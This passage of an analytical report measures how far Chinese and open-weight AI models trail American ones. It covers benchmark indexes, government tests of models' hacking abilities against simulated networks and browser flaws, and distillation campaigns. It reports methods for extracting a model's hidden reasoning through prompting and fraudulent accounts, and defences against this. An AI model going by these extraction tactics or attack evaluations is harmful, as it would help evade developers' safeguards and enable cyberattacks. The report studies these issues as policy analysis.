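Another limitation of the East German study is that none of its 16 industries covers armaments, even though "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the Stasi's index. The Barcelona School of Economics summary *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives other reasons for caution: East Germany had a planned economy and was under a Western trade embargo, and spying has changed greatly since 1989.

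The findings that also appear in the military cases seem most likely to hold for weapons. For example, the steel plants that had equipment but no training resemble the Chinese engineers who could copy the R-2 from Soviet drawings but at first failed to design a longer missile. A lack of teachers may hurt a weapons programme sooner than a steel plant, because a plant can run the same furnace for 20 years, while a missile can be obsolete in five.

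## Measurements of the present lag in AI

The lag between AI models is fairly easy to express in months, which nobody can sensibly do for East Germany's productivity gap. One counts back from the release of a follower's model to the day a leading model first scored as high. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and dates.

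### From a score to a number of days

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the open-weight lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December.

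Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro before its weights were released. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, dates the launch to 23 October, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model was already available through Moonshot's apps and API. The lag counted to the launch is 52 days, which is the better figure for comparing Moonshot with Anthropic. The 64-day figure is better for someone who wants to download the model.

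By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

A small error in a score can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. If K2.6's true score was 148.4, OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months earlier, and if it was 159.3, K2.6 was about level with the best American models. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this range, because errors in the index are likely to shift rival models' scores in the same direction.

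### General ability and hacking

Epoch AI's average lag for 2026 is four months, slightly longer than the three months it found in October 2025. Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared countries instead. It put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

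*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

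Several groups have measured hacking ability separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models four months older. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the lag had shortened, while Epoch AI's general index showed it growing slightly.

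The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the hacking tasks AI models can do by how long those tasks would take a person. The length of the tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, so the tasks they could do were roughly half as long.

| Measurement | Method | Follower and leader | Lag |
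|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Dates on which models passed set scores | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
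| CAISI, May 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and the best closed models | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | Open and closed models | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of cyber skills | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models | 6–7 months |

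### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ widely even for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it matched American models about two months old. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). UK AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and at least seven on a simulated network, and CAISI found a lag of eight months.

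Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent on both FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that its makers mostly keep private. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the science problems but only 46 percent on the puzzles. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

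One likely reason is that developers train their models on problems like those in public benchmarks, or fail to remove the benchmark questions from the training data. A model can then score well without being equally good at unfamiliar work. Another possible reason is that the private tests cover skills in which Chinese models are weaker. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking test, which draws on challenges from a university's hacking platform.

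CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. A developer that reports its own scores is freer to choose favorable benchmarks. But outside testers often run open-weight models on another company's servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores. CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models.

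The measured lag also depends on the age of the benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for models from different years. A test can no longer separate good models once they all score close to 100 percent. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on the three mathematics contests that CAISI used, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Scores on newer tests can rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the top score on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and that open-weight models were about seven months behind.

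Testers also have to decide how much computing a model may use on each task. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could do grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the usual rate of progress, that improvement would take about ten months. A tester who gave one side a higher limit could therefore create or hide most of the lags in the table. CAISI controlled the limits to prevent this.

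All these measurements rely on release dates, although developers finish their models earlier. The lag between completion dates is

completion lag = release lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a model three months after a leader releases an equivalent one. If the leader kept its model private for four months and the follower for one, the follower finished six months after the leader. If both had kept their models private for the same length of time, the three-month gap between releases would match the gap between completion dates.

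Leaders sometimes hold models back. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public on 9 June. Measuring from the June release therefore understates the lag of a follower that matches Fable 5 by about two months. The best American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, but outsiders cannot work out how many months to add to the measured lag without knowing what Chinese laboratories are holding back.

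A developer can also weaken a model before releasing it. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks. Hacking tests of the public version therefore tend to underestimate what Moonshot can build.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was three to five months behind on general indexes in July 2026, but it did much worse on hacking tests. A week after its launch, the British and American testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

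The score gives credit for partial progress. The gap was wider at the most dangerous step, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models reached that step with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 reached it with none.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built a way through it.

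These results allow a rough upper limit on K3's lag, although UK AISI and CAISI did not convert them into months. UK AISI had found that GLM-5.2 got about as far in this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. K3 got further, so on this test it was probably less than eight months behind. The browser-flaw test gives no such limit, and K3 may have been further behind on it.

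The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical difference between K3 and an American model may therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

### Open models and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models is different from China's lag, even though most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka's figures for Amazon Ergo show the difference. Ergo was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, with 323 points, but it was 175 days behind Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December. American companies already had better models and had kept them closed.

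Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's strongest models will not remain free to download. If so, open-weight models could fall further behind while Chinese laboratories kept pace. The open-weight lag matters to a criminal group or a small country that will use whatever it can download. A comparison of what the American and Chinese governments could draw on needs to include the best models in each country, open or closed.

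People who compare the countries directly tend to give longer lags than the 64 days that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. In April 2026, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates of about seven months. In November, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that American limits on chips and distillation might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong evidence that at least one Chinese laboratory was closer than these estimates by the autumn, but Raschka's result comes from a single index, and private tests usually give longer lags.

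### The compute gap

The usual explanation for China's remaining lag is that its developers have fewer and worse chips. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Wang likewise puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's.

The gap is even wider between individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates the Horinger site's computing power as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and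 expects it to be equivalent to 141,000 in early 2028.

American export controls keep China from buying the best foreign chips or the machines needed to make its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The gap between the two countries is smaller than 25 to one, partly because Chinese companies also own foreign chips.

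A laboratory short of compute can train fewer large models, try fewer ideas, and has less capacity to serve customers. DeepSeek admitted in April that it could not offer V4 Pro to most of its customers because it lacked chips. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits American export controls with helping to create the seven-month lead and argues that stricter controls could extend it to years.

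But compute cannot be the whole explanation, because China trails by much less in models than in computing power. The amount of computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that rate sevenfold growth takes a little over two years. If both countries' computing power had grown equally fast, China would now have about as much as the United States had two years ago, yet its models are only months behind.

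Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that a follower can roughly match a leader's model with much less training compute. xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 1/86 as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six and a half months later. Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure speculative. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than K2.5 and took roughly 11 times as much compute, by another speculative estimate. Better methods let later developers do more with the same chips, and distillation may also have helped.

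Compute may matter more for overtaking the leader than for following it closely, since a leader has to spend compute on experiments that fail. The effect of compute is hard to separate from that of other advantages. Wang notes that American laboratories earn far more revenue, which pays for chips and also attracts researchers, including many from China.

### From a model's score to military use

A benchmark lag measures the gap between models, but armed forces gain little from a model until they adopt it. Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory explains why adoption can take years, argued in the same Council on Foreign Relations article that countries gain power from AI by using good-enough systems quickly and widely. A somewhat weaker model that is cheap and open may spread further than a better one.

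For some tasks, a model several months behind is good enough. Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch AI describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. An attacker who can do that may gain little from a model that scores higher.

An army can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending the developer any data or asking permission, so it could start on the day the weights come out. It would still need military data, secure connections to its other systems, officers who know when to trust the answers, and enough chips to serve many units at once.

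Chinese military procurement notices and research papers mention DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's family of models) and other models, which is good evidence that military buyers and engineers are interested in them. But a notice records what a unit wanted to buy, and a paper may describe only a prototype or a simulation. Neither usually shows whether ordinary units use the model or whether it has made their decisions faster or better. Measuring a lag in fielded capability requires knowing the dates when American and Chinese units could first do the same job equally well with AI, and procurement notices are poor evidence of those dates.

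## Distillation: what experiments and reported campaigns show

Chinese developers trail the American frontier by only months, although they have far less compute. American officials say the main reason the gap is so small is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the answers of a leader's model. The follower thus benefits from compute that the leader paid for. Experiments suggest that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, which could shorten its lag by anywhere from a few weeks to several months.

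### What a follower can get from a teacher model

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each it calculates a probability for every token it knows. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Commercial APIs don't give customers enough information for that, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Followers therefore train on the text the teacher wrote, and researchers call such text *synthetic data*. For each token, training tries to reduce

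loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher chose. If the student gave Canberra 20 percent, its loss is 1.6. If training raises that to 90 percent, the loss falls to 0.1.

Developers train a model in stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates a smaller set of very good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries problems, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a teacher model.

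| Use | What the teacher supplies | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Generating examples | New tasks and good answers to them | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Supplying reasoning | The steps that lead to an answer | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Cleaning data | Judgements on which texts are duplicates, junk or wrong | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Grading | Scores for the student's own attempts | Reinforcement learning |

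American companies usually hide their models' raw reasoning, partly for fear of distillation. Followers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

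A grader matters most when correctness is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether someone has translated a large codebase into another programming language without losing features.

The follower still has to do the reinforcement learning itself. Its model must learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts don't show where it tends to go wrong. A teacher model can supply problems and scores, but the follower has to generate the attempts on its own chips, which Lambert points out takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

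Imitating a teacher first can make those attempts much more productive. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 16 tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^16

A student model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 16 tries. If imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance is 81 percent. Followers can also manage without imitation. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning, although this was less efficient.

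### What the experiments found

In the best-known experiment, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the models' scores on AIME (a mathematics contest for American high-school students), MATH (a broader set of contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

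| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A follower that distils into a small model can therefore look close to the leader on one test and be far behind on another.

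The saving in compute varies just as much. Epoch AI finds that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. DeepSeek also had an advantage that most followers lack, because it owned the teacher model and could train the students on its full reasoning.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small models provide similar evidence. GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, but people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. The small models do noticeably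 worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling many facts.

From this evidence, Epoch AI concludes that distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier on a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. One comparison counts tokens and another counts weights, and neither converts directly into compute. The saving can be much larger for a follower that wants only one narrow skill.

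Distillation requires a modest amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and the Allen Institute used about 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3. Choosing the data is harder. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons they did not expect. A student can also overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good internal distillation.

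Distillation predates the present dispute. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained in 2023 on text produced with OpenAI's models. Those were small academic models, so they provide little evidence of what distillation does for a frontier laboratory today.

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has trained one of their models with and without outputs from American models to compare the results. According to CNAS, that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has.

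### Outputs that are harder to learn from

Researchers are trying to make a teacher model's answers useful to customers but poor training material. Early methods changed the probabilities with which the teacher picks each token. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows that these methods are easy to defeat. They leave repeated words, broken grammar or abrupt changes of subject in the teacher's reasoning, so a distiller can use a small model to find and discard the damaged examples.

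Their own method deletes a few sentences from the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished. It removes those with an unusually strong influence on what follows, which it finds by measuring which earlier sentences the model gives the most attention later on. Many of them are plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and contain no calculation. The final answer stays the same and the remaining reasoning still makes sense to a reader, but students trained on it did worse on mathematics and general knowledge. The teachers had 7 and 12 billion weights and the students between 1 and 3 billion, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

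*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against distillers who use many accounts that leaves each answer as it is. A language model's answers depend partly on random numbers, so the same question normally gets varied replies. The defence uses the same random numbers for similar questions from different accounts, so the replies overlap. A customer with one account notices nothing. In the simplest version, a distiller with *K* accounts that each collect *T* answers gets only *T* different answers instead of *K* × *T*. The error from having too little data shrinks with the square root of the number of different answers, so against a distiller with 50 accounts, the defence would make that error about seven times larger.

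In that extreme case, the distiller cannot choose its questions. A distiller that gives every account different questions should lose much less. In a more realistic test with a 397-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher, students still became worse at mathematics and programming.

Neither defence has a known effect on a follower's lag. Other evaluations that Hartman and colleagues cite found that how well such defences work depends on the task and on how many questions the distiller can ask. A company can also keep its best model private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it then gives up most of that model's sales.

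### What American companies have reported

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect outputs from American models and train the next version of its R1 model. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) printed Bloomberg's report. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model, but did not say who ran it.

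Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, it accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million more through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

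Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them for MiniMax. The same assumption gives a rough total for each company.

| Accused company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets | Tokens on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | 1.5–4 billion |
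| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 290–720 billion |

Lambert thinks the two larger February campaigns collected enough data to improve a model's fine-tuning noticeably, but that DeepSeek's would have made a negligible difference. A third of the February total would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's whole fine-tuning set of about 6.4 billion tokens, which CNAS overstates as orders of magnitude larger. Dividing the total equally among the three campaigns is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges and probably collected fewer than 6.4 billion tokens.

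SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that the figures all come from Anthropic. No outsider has verified them. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's product plans, but it has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also wants tighter chip export controls and was preparing to go public, so it had reasons to present its technology as worth stealing and in need of protection.

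Counting exchanges may also overstate how much of the traffic was distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there buy access from resellers known as *transfer stations*, which route requests through many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some exchanges that Anthropic attributes to a laboratory could be engineers getting help with their own code. But the figures include only the campaigns that Anthropic detected against its own models.

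Anthropic has not quantified what the accused companies gained. Its representative told Fox News that the company could not do so precisely but that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial".

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This matters for the lag because a distiller with accounts and questions ready can start learning from a new model almost at once.

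### The American advisory and its dates

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the companies had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it shortens development significantly, but they do not say by how much. They did not publish the intelligence behind these claims.

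Some of the advisory's dates do not fit its allegations. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The original versions of those two models, which made DeepSeek famous, came out in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models cannot have contributed to them because they were released later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August.

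The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek issued updates to both models under the same names during 2025. That would explain most of the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could be relevant to how DeepSeek caught up in January 2025. The errors make the advisory poor evidence that distillation explains that progress, though they don't rule out that DeepSeek did some distilling.

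The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot would have had little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, disabled it worldwide a few days later because of new US government restrictions, and restored it in July, the same month Moonshot released K3. Moonshot would have had less than eight weeks to collect the data, train on it and test the result, and Fable 5 was offline for much of that time. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 only in the last part of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it cannot account for most of what K3 could do. Moonshot may, however, have used older Claude models earlier.

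### Main cause or one factor

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's version, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), reports that distillation has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use. The examples come from the developers themselves, so they don't depend on American accusations. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

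These documents prove that the practice is common and openly discussed, but most of the published projects are small. The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories. None of the documents shows that Beijing ordered anyone to copy American models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert does not consider it crucial and doubts that its effect can easily be expressed in months. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner judged it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary cause. Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and once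 sat on OpenAI's board, has no obvious reason to play down the practice.

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble if distillation weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but distillation is cheap, so it would be worthwhile even if it saved only a little. CNAS also notes that China has few companies like those that supply American laboratories with expert-written problems and solutions, which suggests that Chinese developers depend on American models for such material. But Chinese laboratories could hire some of the country's many mathematicians and programmers to write examples, so they may use American models simply because doing so is faster and cheaper.

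Benchmark scores cannot settle the argument, because Chinese models' weakness on abstract puzzles could mean either that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract or that they chose to concentrate on commercially useful ones.

By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well about six months later. If distillation reduced the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of 3, everything else together reduced it by a factor of about 3.7, and distillation would be one large cause among several. If distillation reduced it by a factor of 6, the upper limit from Olmo 3, everything else reduced it by a factor of only about 1.8, and the American official would be right about this model.

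The lower figure seems more likely for K2.5. Moonshot could not see Claude's full reasoning, and it had to do its own reinforcement learning. It could also use half a year of published research that OpenAI did not have when it trained GPT-5. Distillation therefore probably explains a substantial part, but less than half, of China's progress.

### Beijing's answer and the law

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that some American companies had distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects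 the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended the technique but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese officials made no firm commitments.

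The ministry is right that distillation is normal. Anthropic says so too, and American laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies also build on Chinese models. The Fudan article points out that the coding company Cursor based Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs without permission and does not offer Claude in China. The ministry's statement doesn't address the alleged use of false accounts.

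No law forbids distillation itself. Using a model's outputs against its owner's terms is a breach of contract, and Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data this way might also count as acquiring trade secrets improperly. No court has clearly decided whether distillation infringes intellectual property. According to CNAS, using fraudulent accounts may violate American laws on wire fraud and unauthorised computer access. But many of the resellers are outside the United States and can reopen under another name.

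As of mid-2026, export controls did not cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US official who administered such controls, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that sending questions to a model through an API does not count as exporting it. One bill in Congress would let the government control foreigners' access to sensitive American technology through the cloud, and another would direct it to identify and punish distillers.

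### From compute to months

A saving in compute can be converted into time by asking how long the frontier takes to grow by the same factor. *Effective compute* is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the improvement in methods, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles it. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *r* each year, it grows by *r*^*t* in *t* years. Distillation that multiplies a follower's effective compute by *g* is therefore worth the *t* at which *r*^*t* = *g*, or

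*t* = ln *g* / ln *r* years

With *g* = 3 and *r* = 12, this gives 0.44 years, or 5.3 months. The value of 12 assumes that each year training compute grows fourfold and better methods triple what each unit of compute can do. The true rate could be well above or below 12.

| Saving in compute (*g*) | *r* = 4 | *r* = 12 | *r* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
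| 3 times | 9.5 months | 5.3 months | 3.9 months |
| 6 times | 15.5 months | 8.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 10 times | 19.9 months | 11.1 months | 8.1 months |

The faster the frontier moves, the less a given saving shortens the follower's lag. At *r* = 12, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 11.1 months behind. A threefold gain from distillation would cut that to 5.8 months. That figure is within the range of the measured lags, but other values of *g* and *r* would fit about as well, so the match doesn't confirm the calculation.

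The follower also needs time to collect the teacher model's outputs and train on them. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted about six weeks, and Epoch AI suggests three months as a plausible length for a new training run. If a follower waited for a new American model, collected data for six weeks and then began a three-month run that it would not otherwise have needed, distillation would save it less than one of the 5.3 months.

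That deduction is usually too large, since a follower has to train its model with or without a teacher. If only the six weeks of collecting are extra, the saving is a little under four months. A follower that collects data while pre-training its own model saves the full 5.3 months. One to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate if *g* is about 3 and *r* about 12, but both are uncertain enough that the true saving could fall outside that range. If the frontier moves fast enough and the gain is only twofold, stopping to collect data and start a new run would take more time than it saves.

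The formula also assumes that distillation improves everything a model can do. If a student model has mainly learned to do well on popular benchmarks, the formula will overstate the months saved.

A follower that distils each new generation of models stays a few months closer to the leader than it otherwise would, but this saving does not accumulate from one generation to the next. If American companies managed to stop all distillation of their models, the lag would probably grow by about as many months as distillation now saves. It would grow gradually, because Chinese developers would keep the data they had already collected and could go on learning from one another's open models.

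## Stolen weights, code and trade secrets in AI

A follower that steals a leader's weights has the model itself and doesn't have to train its own, as it would with distillation. The leader can't take the weights back, though it can close the accounts a follower uses for distillation. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights, so estimates of how much time this would save are based on reasoning. The best-documented theft in AI involved plans for Google's chips and data centres.

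### What a thief can take and how long it stays useful

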